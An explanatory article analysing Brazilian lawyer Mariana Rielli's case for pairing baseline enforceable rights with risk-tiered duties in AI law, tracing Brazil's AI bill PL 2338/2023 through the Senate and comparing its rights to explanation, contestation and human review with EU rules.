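# Mariana Rielli's argument for combining rights-based and risk-based AI regulation

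## Mariana Rielli, Data Privacy Brasil and the Brazilian AI bill

Mariana Rielli is a Brazilian lawyer who works on data protection and AI regulation. She argues that an AI law should give everyone affected by a system a baseline of enforceable rights, and should adjust the additional duties of companies and public bodies according to the level of risk. Her main example is Brazil's general AI bill, PL (*projeto de lei*) 2338/2023. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, and it has been before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since then. Until July 2026 Rielli helped to run Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that took part in drafting the bill and then campaigned for it.

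### Career and organisation

Rielli has a law degree from the University of São Paulo and has worked for nonprofit organisations since 2014. Her Tech Policy Press contributor profile lists a post as research and advocacy adviser at ARTICLE 19 Brazil, part of an international group that defends freedom of expression, and consulting work for the Alianza por la Libre Expresión e Información. She joined Data Privacy Brasil in March 2019, led its Privacy and Data Protection Observatory, and later coordinated projects and institutional development.

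The same profile still lists her as the organisation's co-director, which is outdated. According to Data Privacy Brasil's team page, she was co-executive director from July 2023 to July 2026 and now sits on its Members' Council. She also studied philosophy at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where her master's degree dealt with data and digital societies. Rafael Zanatta, her co-author on the bill, is now executive director, and co-founder Bruno Bioni chairs the council.

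Data Privacy Brasil began in 2018 as a training school and added a research association in 2020; the two merged in 2026. It does research, teaching and advocacy, and says it has trained more than 6,000 professionals. It has also run training for the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, which would coordinate AI oversight under the version of the bill that the Senate approved (the Senate text).

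Data Privacy Brasil is connected to the bill mainly through Bioni. In 2022 the Senate convened a commission of jurists to write a draft, and Bioni contributed to its work while co-directing the organisation. In a Senado Federal transcript of the commission's proceedings, a speaker thanks Bioni and four other group coordinators for producing several chapters of the draft. When the bill reached the Senate the following year, Zanatta and Bioni's *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2023) welcomed it and praised the choice of strong legislation centred on rights. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) also lists Zanatta as a participant for Data Privacy Brasil in a Senate session on 11 June 2024.

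The philanthropic organisation Luminate funds a project, described in Data Privacy Brasil's *AI with Rights*, whose stated aim is a "citizen-based and rights-centered regulation" of AI in Brazil. The project works on the federal bill, the government's national AI strategy and the international norms that Brazil supports.

Any praise for the bill from Rielli or her colleagues comes from people who took part in the process, though that doesn't make her argument wrong. They have not endorsed everything in the bill. Data Privacy Brasil opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024, which the Senate text permits in listed cases, and it objected publicly when the Senate's rapporteur weakened parts of the text that November.

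### Her two main statements on the subject

Rielli's position on rights and risk in AI law has to be pieced together from two sources of different kinds, fifteen months apart, because she has not written a book or long article on the subject.

In the earlier one, Rielli speaks for herself, as a panellist at the World Trade Organization's Public Forum in Geneva on 14 September 2023. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The intersection between AI regulation in the South and digital trade clauses*, her organisation had arranged the session with REBRIP, a Brazilian network that works on trade and regional integration. The other speakers were Sofía Scasserra of the Transnational Institute and Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research. The panel discussed clauses in trade agreements that stop governments from demanding to see a program's source code. Rielli described the Brazilian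 bill as a law that such clauses could hinder. She defined the rights-based and risk-based approaches only afterwards, when someone in the audience asked how they differed in practice.

The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Unveiling Trade Secrets*. She spoke for about seventeen minutes in all, and the answer that matters most here takes up roughly two of them. It is an unprepared reply, and a reader should not lean on its exact wording as on a drafted text. (Digital Watch also prints machine-made summaries above the transcript. One of them credits her definitions to the audience, but in the transcript they are plainly hers.)

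The later source, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), examines the bill in the days between the Senate committee's vote and the full Senate's vote. It is a written piece, much more detailed than the panel, and it covers the text the committee had just approved, whereas the panel discussed the bill as first introduced. It is also advocacy. Zanatta and Rielli write as "an organization that has followed this topic for four years" and call for both houses to approve the bill. Readers can't tell which sentences are Rielli's, so the paper's claims count as the views of both authors, and often of their employer.

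The 2024 analysis takes some of its vocabulary from a longer study by the same organisation, *Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023), and quotes it on risk regulation. The study compared regulatory models inside and outside Brazil. Rielli appears in it only as one of the organisation's directors, so its arguments are not evidence of hers.

### Risk-based and rights-based regulation

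Risk-based regulation sets duties according to how likely and how severe a system's harms are. The lawmaker, or an authority acting under the law, sorts AI systems into risk tiers and attaches duties to each. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and software that suggests films. A bad ranking can deprive someone of a livelihood, so the hiring program falls into a high tier and the company must assess its effects on people's rights before putting it on the market. A bad film suggestion does little harm, so the company has few or no extra duties for that program. Bioni and colleagues described risk-based regulation as a way to "calibrate the weight of regulation" to the level of risk in a given context.

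Rights-based regulation gives people affected by an AI system rights they can enforce, whatever the system's risk level. As Rielli said at the panel, "there is a baseline, and you can litigate." For example, someone who writes to a bank about a lost card and gets an answer from a chatbot may have a right to know that no human wrote it. If the bank does not tell them, they can demand the information and, if necessary, go to court, without first having to show that the chatbot is dangerous.

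The approaches also differ in who acts first to apply the law. In a purely tiered system, the company classifies its product and a regulator checks the classification, but a person who has been harmed may have no legal standing. A purely rights-based system lets that person act at once, provided they know an AI system was involved and can afford to complain. This is one reason a lawmaker might want both approaches, and they are compatible. A statute can grant some rights to everyone, grant further rights to people affected by high-risk systems, and impose duties on companies that increase with the risk tier of their systems.

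The Senate text combines the two approaches. It bans some uses of AI and places heavier duties on a list of high-risk ones. It also contains a short list of baseline rights, which apply to every AI system, and a second list, including the right to an explanation, for people affected by high-risk systems.

Observers have labelled the bill in different ways because it contains both techniques. Rielli told the panel in 2023 that the Brazilian proposal "does not adopt a risk-based model" and called it rights-based, with elements of risk that adjust how the rights take effect. She contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, which she described as very much risk-based. Laura Schertel Mendes, who helped lead the jurists' commission, used both labels when she and Kira wrote of a "rights-based and risk-based regulatory framework" in *The road to regulation of artificial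 intelligence* (2023). In its case study *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, called the approach risk-based and likened it to the EU's.

Part of the disagreement is only about emphasis. Still, Rielli's 2023 description is hard to apply unchanged to the later text. It also differs from her joint analysis with Zanatta, in which they call risk regulation "a central component of AI governance" and welcome the survival of the tiers. "Rights-based, with risk adjusting the duties" is a fair name for the design she favours. Whether that name fits the Senate text depends on which rights people have regardless of risk and which they gain only when a system counts as high-risk.

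### From a bill of principles to the Senate text

Brazil's debate over AI law began with an earlier bill, PL 21/2020, rather than with a contest between rights and risk. The bill set out foundations, principles and guidelines for AI but very little that anyone could enforce. The Chamber of Deputies passed it. Researchers quoted by CIVICUS found it "laconic or vague" on risk assessment and oversight. A law professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro told CIVICUS that industry had favoured the bill, and objected that "we would have only the industry regulating itself."

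Zanatta and Rielli write that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector wanted a law of principles without any mechanism for regulating risk, while Data Privacy Brasil told the Senate in public hearings that such a law would not work without specific rules for high and excessive risks. The organisation, which now advocates a rights-based law, was then defending risk tiers against opponents who wanted neither tiers nor new rights. This helps to explain why Rielli treats rights-based and risk-based regulation as complementary.

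Pressure from civil society led the Senate to look for a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and Mendes, a professor at the University of Brasília, led its commission of jurists, which worked through 2022. The members split into thematic groups, held public hearings and international seminars, and received more than 100 outside suggestions. Rielli said at the panel that a chief concern had been to avoid merely translating what Europe was then discussing. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the result as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023.

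The bill then spent nineteen months in the Senate, where a temporary committee on AI took charge of it. In December 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a substitute that left out the chapter on rights. Mendes and Kira called this a setback, but the chapter stayed in the bill. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the member who writes a committee's report and the text it votes on), presented a preliminary report in June 2024 and revised it several times.

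During those months, the senators replaced the planned single central authority with a network of existing regulators, such as those for telecommunications, health products and banking, coordinated by the ANPD. This change affects how any right in the law would work in practice. Other revisions, made under pressure from industry, cut some of the protections in the text.

Gomes accepted 49 of nearly 200 amendments in whole or in part, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*. The text also took in provisions from seven other proposals, including PL 21/2020, the bill of principles it was meant to replace. The committee met on the morning of 5 December 2024, with Senator Carlos Viana in the chair, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), and approved the text unanimously. The full Senate approved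 it on 10 December.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Two years later, Brazil still has no general AI law. According to a commentary by the legal directory Chambers, the bill went to a special committee in the Chamber of Deputies, with Luisa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. If the deputies change the Senate text, the bill returns to the Senate before it can go to the president for signature.

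PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported on 8 June that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted the special committee to vote by the next day and the full house by the end of the month. On 9 June 2026, Motta postponed the vote. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that Ribeiro's text was not finished and that progress would depend on talks with the Senate first. The Senate would have the final say on any changes, so an agreement in advance could avoid a second dispute there.

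By mid-July Congress had postponed its decision on the bill until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) covered his work on the bill. On 1 October Senado Notícias, the Senate's news service, reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) that the bill was under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached.

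No vote was reported in November or the first days of December, and the Chamber's handling of other technology bills gives little reason to expect one soon. On 17 November Motta postponed a vote on a government bill about competition in digital markets, according to Bahia Notícias' *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo que prevê a regulação*. He had also promised a vote by mid-November on a bill about social media in elections, but that bill will probably slip to 2027 because its working group never met, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Projeto para estabelecer regras para redes sociais nas eleições trava na Câmara* (2026).

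A separate bill could also give Brazilians some of the rights at issue. In June 2026 a congressional committee on science and technology approved a bill for consumers of AI services, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would require transparency from providers and audits for algorithmic discrimination, and would give consumers the right to have a person review an automated decision.

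## Rielli's case that risk tiers are not enough

Rielli gave her reasons for wanting baseline rights in answer to two questions at the Geneva panel in September 2023. One was how rights-based and risk-based regulation differ in practice, and a later one concerned AI's effects on social and economic rights. Put in order, her answers in the Digital Watch transcript amount to this argument:

1. Risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its impact.
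2. Under risk-based regulation, duties begin only once someone has identified a concrete risk.
3. Harms that are very likely but have a modest impact therefore lead to weak duties, or none.
4. Most people do not know that an automated system has affected them, and they cannot trace the harm back to it.
5. Everyone therefore needs a right to transparency that they can enforce in court, whatever the risk. The level of risk can still affect what a company must disclose, and whether it must do so before, during or after the system's use.

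Rielli did not present these points as a single argument. She made the remark about people not knowing in her later answer, where she called for a smaller gap in information between companies and the public. The remark still belongs in the argument because her other points show only that tiers leave gaps, not why a right to information should fill them.

Another speaker, evidently Deborah James, described the panel's best-known type of case, an unfair dismissal. A worker who suspects an algorithm has to persuade a union representative, a lawyer and a court before anyone can inspect it. James wanted companies to prove in advance that such systems respect workers' rights, as drug makers must prove that medicines are safe. Rielli asked instead for information that people can demand and sue for. James's proposal is closer to what risk-based laws require of high-risk systems.

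### Likely harms with a modest impact

The claim that likely but modest harms escape regulation does not follow from the formula. Suppose a phone company's billing program has a 90% chance of overcharging each customer by R$50, and an insurer's claims program has a 0.1% chance of wrongly refusing each customer R$45,000. The expected loss per customer is the probability multiplied by the amount:

- Billing program: 0.9 × R$50 = R$45
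- Claims program: 0.001 × R$45,000 = R$45

If each company has a million customers, the billing program takes R$50 from about 900,000 people, and the claims program costs about 1,000 people R$45,000 each. Both totals are about R$45 million, so a regulator who applied the formula strictly would put the two programs in the same tier. The billing program would fall into a lower tier only if the regulator considered the size of each loss and ignored how often it happens. Rielli's objection therefore applies to tiers based on severity, but not to the formula she quoted.

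One reason to give severity extra weight is that equal expected losses may not be equally bad. A family that loses R$45,000 can lose its home, while most people can absorb a loss of R$50. But R$50 matters a great deal to a very poor household, and a tier based on the typical customer doesn't account for that.

Zanatta and Rielli describe the high-risk uses in the Senate text as those where the likelihood and severity of harm are significant. If both must be significant, the billing program falls outside the high-risk tier because each loss is small, and the claims program may fall outside it because losses are rare. The text relies mainly on a list of uses, such as hiring, student admissions and medical diagnosis, so nobody has to assess likelihood and severity for every product.

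The list also weakens her claim that duties begin only when someone identifies a concrete risk. Legislators identify the risk in advance for a whole category, so a company that sells hiring software has duties even if no one has found a fault in it. Her point holds better for uses outside the list, although other laws still apply to them. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* describes a case that the consumer group IDEC brought against ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo. The company was fined R$500,000 under consumer law for collecting people's biometric data for advertising without informed consent.

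### Would better tiers be enough?

A defender of tiers can reply that lawmakers should count frequent small harms properly and move the billing program to a higher tier. The Senate text allows this by letting authorities add new high-risk uses according to the likelihood and severity of harm, a power that Zanatta and Rielli call crucial. Bioni and colleagues wrote that such criteria keep a law from going out of date. For the billing program alone, the reply is convincing, because a regulator could count the people affected as well as the loss to each.

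The argument that an authority can add harmful uses to a list of risky ones is less convincing when people cannot tell that a system has harmed them. The authority has to learn about a harm before it can add the use, and complaints are an obvious way to learn about it. Customers who think that a clerk made a mistake will not complain about an algorithm. If they had a right to know about the system, their complaints would give the authority better evidence for revising the tiers.

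Revision of the high-risk list is also open to political pressure. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the rapporteur removed risks to information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process from the criteria for new high-risk uses shortly before the committee's vote. Legislators can threaten baseline rights too, and one senator's substitute would have deleted the bill's chapter on rights. But once a right is in the statute, only another law can remove it, whereas an authority can keep a harmful use off the high-risk list by not acting.

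Moving every system that causes frequent small harms into the high-risk tier would also be expensive. The phone company would need an algorithmic impact assessment for its billing program, when a notice and a way to complain might be enough. A lawmaker could avoid this by applying a simple disclosure duty to every system, including those in the lowest tier. The company would then have almost the same obligations under either approach, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether customers can enforce the duty themselves or must leave that to the regulator.

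### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Rielli's main example came from the Netherlands, where she was living at the time. She said that automated decision-making to detect welfare fraud had ruined many people's lives and taken away their livelihoods.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by the risk that they were inaccurate. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher scores. The authorities suspended payments to the people the model selected. An official then reviewed each case without being able to see what had produced the score. A missing signature could be enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits a family had received, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked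 what they had done wrong often got no answer.

The number of victims is uncertain. A parliamentary inquiry found that tens of thousands of parents had been accused of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Amnesty International said 42,000 victims had come forward by June 2021. The government told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that it had assessed more than 69,000 compensation applications by the end of 2025, and that recognised victims had received an average of €40,400. In answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, it said it had paid more than €1.7 billion in total.

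NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports, based on officials' emails and inside sources, that at least 20,000 parents received compensation without really being victims. The state secretary accepted in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that parliament was right to ask about possible overcompensation. Applications for compensation are therefore a poor measure of how many people the authorities harmed, and they do not show how many of those people the model had selected.

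The scandal does little to support the claim about modest harms. The losses were severe, and both the Senate text and the EU AI Act treat systems that decide eligibility for essential welfare benefits as high-risk. The Senate text would also require an algorithmic impact assessment. Amnesty International found that the Dutch tax authorities did not assess the risks to human rights before using their system, so a supporter of risk-based regulation could reasonably cite the scandal too. Rielli, however, raised it in answer to the question about social rights, not as proof that tiers miss small harms.

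The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better evidence that people cannot trace a harm to an automated system. The model had been in use since 2013, but the Dutch data protection authority did not officially establish that nationality played a role until July 2020. Amnesty International plausibly argued that more openness could have exposed the discrimination earlier, but openness about the model would not have changed the harsh repayment rules. Amnesty itself described the model as a small but important part of a scandal with many causes.

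The Dutch case also shows a problem with Rielli's conclusion. She described the baseline as a right to ask companies for information, but people who do not know that a system has affected them will not ask, so companies and public bodies would have to tell them unprompted. Asking did not help many Dutch parents either. Data protection law already required some transparency, but Amnesty International said parents still lacked meaningful information because those duties were poorly enforced and limited in scope. Court action, the remedy Rielli emphasised, can also come too late for a family that has lost its income.

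### Welfare in Brazil and existential risk

Rielli added that Brazil's large welfare system also uses automated decision-making at several stages, alongside human involvement. She did not name a case, but an article from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice describes one. During the pandemic, an algorithm assessed requests for emergency aid, and many vulnerable people did not get it because the data were wrong. The article, by a former Data Privacy Brasil staff member, gives no figure. As in the Netherlands, the harm was serious and the use would count as high-risk under the Senate text. An explanation could have been especially useful, because an applicant who learns which record is wrong can try to correct it.

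She used these examples to criticise the attention given to existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. She thought excitement about generative AI and existential risk had produced a narrative that "purposefully ignores or tries to conceal" harms that had already happened. Her criticism would be fair if legislators neglected welfare software because they were preoccupied with future disasters.

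But Rielli gave no evidence that anyone was deliberately concealing present harms, and past harms from welfare systems are not evidence that a future catastrophe is unlikely. Her own formula gives weight to an improbable event if its impact is large enough. To dismiss existential risk under that formula, she would have had to argue that its probability was extremely low, which she did not do. Lawmakers can also address both present harms and future catastrophe. The Senate text regulates welfare decisions, bans autonomous weapons and addresses systemic risk from general-purpose AI, and Zanatta and Rielli called for its approval.

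### Reasons specific to Brazil

Some of Rielli's reasons come from Brazilian society and law. She said the drafters had considered the country's inequality and racism when they defined discrimination and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination is unlawful disadvantage to a group caused by a rule or criterion that looks neutral. Bioni and colleagues traced these definitions to the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status in Brazil.

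This matters for risk tiers because a low overall error rate can hide that a program makes most of its errors about Black Brazilians. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice reported that more than 90% of the people arrested in Brazil with the help of facial recognition were Black. That figure shows which group would suffer most from mistaken arrests, but it does not by itself prove that the software was at fault, since police decide where to use it and whom to look for.

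Rielli also based her case on the constitution, which protects personal data as a fundamental right. People have that right however risky an AI system is, so it gives lawmakers a legal basis for a baseline that covers everyone. But she wanted the baseline to cover every AI system, and the right doesn't support that for systems that can affect people without using their personal data, such as one that times traffic lights.

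Her last reason was collective redress, which allows an organisation to sue on behalf of many people. Hardly any of the phone company's customers would hire a lawyer over R$50, but a consumer group could bring one case for all 900,000 of them, much as IDEC did against ViaQuatro.

Rielli told the panel that the bill was "very explicit" in protecting social rights and providing for collective redress. On social rights, however, Bioni and colleagues found in her organisation's own study that the bill did not expressly include collective rights such as the right to work and environmental rights. Her description became less accurate in 2024, when the rapporteur removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments.

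### Her wording in 2023 and 2024

Rielli said in 2023 that the Brazilian bill was not risk-based. This seems to conflict with her 2024 analysis with Zanatta, in which they treat risk regulation as central.

The remark was too strong even for the 2023 bill. Bioni and colleagues wrote that year that the bill sorted systems into excessive risk, high risk and a residual category, and that it was the Brazilian proposal closest to the international trend towards risk-based regulation. Before the panel, Servilha, Pigatto and Rodriguez (2023) also wrote in *At the WTO Public Forum, Data Privacy Brasil and REBRIP will discuss* that obligations would increase when a system had significant effects on people. Rielli acknowledged the bill's elements of risk in her next sentence, and her point was that the bill started from rights.

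Rielli's position therefore changed in emphasis between 2023 and 2024. Her organisation had already defended risk tiers before the panel, and the 2024 analysis still supports rights that apply regardless of risk. Her aims also differed. In Geneva she was explaining to an international audience how the bill differed from the EU's proposal, while in December 2024 she and Zanatta were defending the tiers against attempts to weaken them.

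Rielli did not change her view in the joint analysis, which neither gives up the baseline nor accepts that people should have enforceable rights only against high-risk systems. However, it endorses a text that reserves the right to an explanation for people affected by high-risk systems, so the baseline includes less than her words in Geneva might suggest.

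## The rights in the Brazilian bill, compared with EU law

The Senate text gives everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, the rights to information, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. It reserves explanation, contestation and human review for people affected by high-risk systems. The bill therefore includes the baseline that Rielli defends, but that baseline leaves out the rights a person would use to challenge a particular decision.

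The original bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), went further. It let anyone affected by a system ask for an explanation. The rights to contest an output and to have a human review it depended on how seriously the output affected the person, not on the system's risk tier.

| Right | May 2023 bill | Senate text | Nearest EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All systems | All systems | AI Act, Articles 50 and 26(11) |
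| Non-discrimination | All systems | All systems | Equality directives |
| Explanation | All systems | High-risk systems | AI Act, Article 86; GDPR, Article 15 |
| Contestation | Outputs with legal or significant effects | High-risk systems | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Human review | Outputs with legal or significant effects | High-risk systems | GDPR, Article 22 |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk.

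### Information

Article 5 of the Senate text, reproduced in Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), entitles people to free and easily understood information about their interactions with AI systems. Standard icons or symbols must show when an interaction is automated. Only systems used exclusively for cybersecurity and cyber defence are exempt. One difficulty with Rielli's argument in Geneva was that some people would never think to ask, and an icon can reach them.

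But the 2023 bill went much further. It required that people be told, before they used a system or signed a contract, what kinds of decision the system made, who operated it, what part humans played, which categories of personal data it used and how accurate it was.

The 2023 wording also covered automated decisions, whereas the Senate text mentions only interactions. If someone emails a CV to an employer, who runs it through a screening program, the employer could argue that the applicant only sent an email and never interacted with AI. A court might disagree, because the right belongs to anyone "affected" by a system, but the 2023 wording would have avoided the dispute.

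EU law treats the two situations separately. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Article 26(11) covers the emailed CV. An organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is using the system.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

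The Senate text gives everyone a right against unlawful or abusive discrimination and a right to have discriminatory bias corrected. A hiring program discriminates directly if it gives women lower scores because they are women, and it may discriminate indirectly if it penalises gaps in employment, since women more often leave work to care for children.

The definition of indirect discrimination became weaker between the two versions. In Pacheco's bill, a neutral criterion that disadvantaged a group was discriminatory unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. Gomes's committee text of 3 December 2024, in *Complementação de Voto*, treats the criterion as discriminatory only if it is "abusive or unlawful". Under the first version, the employer would be expected to justify the penalty for gaps, whereas under the second, the applicant may have to prove that the penalty is abusive,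 and the definition does not say what would make it so.

The EU's equality directives are closer to the 2023 wording. An employer must show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary, and once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The directives cover race and sex both at work and in shops, but age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. The Brazilian right does not vary by sector in this way. The AI Act adds duties for companies, such as checking training data for bias, but no individual right against discrimination.

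### Explanation

People affected by a high-risk system can ask why it produced a decision, recommendation or prediction. The explanation must be provided free, in plain language and within a reasonable time. The 2023 bill set a limit of fifteen days, renewable once, and listed what the explanation had to contain, including the data used, their source and the main factors in the result. The Senate text leaves deadlines and procedures to the authority, which may simplify them for small companies.

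The explanation must respect trade secrets, and companies implement all three high-risk rights "considering the state of the art". Gomes's text defines this as the reasonable and available technical means, based on evidence and established good practice. A company might therefore argue that nobody can yet explain its model's outputs.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than fifty Brazilian organisations, replies in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Rol de Direitos* (2025) that nobody should deploy a high-risk system that cannot be explained even minimally. That is persuasive for hiring, where an employer can use a simpler program or read the applications, but less so for medical diagnosis, where an opaque system might save more lives than a transparent one. The clause does not exempt companies completely, since they must always take effective and proportionate measures. Gomes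 rejected an amendment that would have made the rights also depend on technical feasibility and usefulness.

Article 86 of the AI Act is the closest EU equivalent to the Brazilian right to an explanation. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Brazilian right has no such threshold and also covers recommendations and predictions.

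Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

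The court also ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Article 6 of the Senate text has no such procedure, but it leaves the details of explanations to regulation, so the Brazilian authority could introduce one.

### Contestation and human review

A person affected by a high-risk system can contest any decision, recommendation or prediction and ask for a review. The separate right to human review covers only decisions, and it depends on the context, the risk and the state of the art. Someone who contests a recommendation may therefore get another automated review.

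The 2023 bill excused a company from human review only when such review was provably impossible, and the company then had to reconsider the case in light of the person's arguments. If an output could have irreversible effects or endanger someone's life, a human had to make the final decision. The Senate text's chapter on rights has no equivalent rule. It requires human supervision of high-risk systems in operation, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would keep systems covered by that exception off the market.

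In the EU, these rights come from Article 22 of the GDPR. It forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The rule applies in every risk tier, but it usually stops applying once a human genuinely makes the decision. The Brazilian right still applies in that case, so a job applicant could demand review even if a recruiter had read the program's recommendation before following it.

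The two systems also differ on enforcement. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority does not have to give the complainant a new decision. Article 11 of the Senate text lets people enforce their rights before an authority or in court, individually or collectively. Some senators tried to delete or restrict this provision, but Gomes refused in his July 2024 report, *Complementação de Voto*, on the ground that the constitution already guarantees the right to petition.

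### How the stronger rights came to depend on risk

The Senate narrowed the rights in stages. Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024) describes an intermediate draft with four rights for everyone, including a right to human choice and participation. Rights to explanation, contestation and human review applied to high-risk systems and to any system that produced "relevant legal outcomes". In July, Gomes said he had reduced the basic rights as part of an asymmetric approach, with heavier duties where the effects were more serious. The text of 3 December omitted the universal right to participation and the rule that applied the other three rights to systems because of their legal effects.

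A person's rights now depend on how a system is classified, but Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Classificação de Riscos* points out that the Senate text makes the preliminary risk assessment optional for companies. Someone who asks for an explanation may first have to argue that the system is high-risk, without having seen any assessment of it.

People lost rights over credit scoring, for example, because it was on the 2023 list of high-risk uses but is not on the Senate's. Someone in the Austrian customer's position would therefore have no right to an explanation under the Senate text, unless the authority added credit scoring to the list.

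Rielli wanted transparency as a baseline for every AI system. The Senate text meets that baseline only in the limited sense that people can know when they are dealing with AI. In the bill she was describing, transparency also included the reasons for a particular result, which the Senate text does not provide for every system.

### A rejected applicant and an overcharged shopper

Suppose a screening program rejects a job applicant because of a two-year gap in her employment. An online shop's pricing program uses another woman's postcode to charge her R$240 for shoes that it sells to others for R$200. The Senate text's high-risk list includes recruitment but not pricing, and the example assumes that no authority has added pricing.

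The applicant can ask why the program rejected her, contest the result and have a person review it. The employer may be able to keep the program's exact weights secret, but it must tell her enough to understand that the gap counted against her. She could then argue that the criterion discriminates indirectly against women, though none of this entitles her to the job.

The shopper has data protection rights, a right not to suffer discrimination and a right to information about her interactions with AI. If her postcode works as a proxy for race, she may have a good discrimination claim. But the bill gives her no right to an explanation showing that her postcode affected the price, so she may never discover that she has a claim.

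Article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, partly fills the gap. It lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions that define their consumer or credit profile. They can also ask for the criteria and procedures used. If the company refuses to disclose these because of trade secrets, the ANPD may audit the processing for discrimination. The shopper could use these provisions if no human set her price, and so could the Austrian customer if her case arose in Brazil.

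Article 20 of the LGPD does not guarantee human review. The 2018 law originally did, but a provisional measure removed the guarantee before the law took effect. Congress restored it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, and Congress let the veto stand. The Senate text therefore gives the applicant, but not the shopper, a guarantee of human review that the LGPD does not provide.

The original bill would have given the shopper more protection, though less than it gave the applicant. She could have demanded an explanation of the price within fifteen days. To contest the price, she would have had to show that it produced relevant legal effects or significantly affected her interests, which is doubtful for R$40.

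A shopper in the EU would face a similar obstacle under the GDPR, because a small surcharge probably does not affect her significantly enough. But EU consumer law requires online traders to tell customers when they have personalised a price by automated means, although it does not require them to explain how.

### What survives of Rielli's contrast with the EU

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave affected people no right to complain or to receive an explanation, which supports the contrast Rielli drew in Geneva. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, Mendes and Kira also treated individual rights and ways to enforce them as a notable difference.

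Much of that difference has since disappeared. The final AI Act gained Articles 85 and 86 while Brazil's Senate was limiting the right to an explanation to high-risk systems. The two texts now give that right to broadly similar groups, although the EU list includes credit scoring. In the EU, the GDPR also gives people enforceable rights regardless of a system's risk tier. Rielli's contrast was fair as a comparison of two AI bills, but it understated the protection Europeans already had.

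The Senate text is still stronger in some respects. It puts contestation, human review and non-discrimination in the AI law itself, and its right to review covers decisions in which a human took part. Zanatta and Rielli explain that it also requires an algorithmic impact assessment from developers or users of high-risk systems, public or private. The AI Act's nearest equivalent, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but not to ordinary private employers.

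Some of the European provisions are not yet in force. The general duty in Article 50 to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, as has the right to complain under Article 85. But the EU has postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III from that date to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the notice required by Article 26(11) and the impact assessments required by Article 27.

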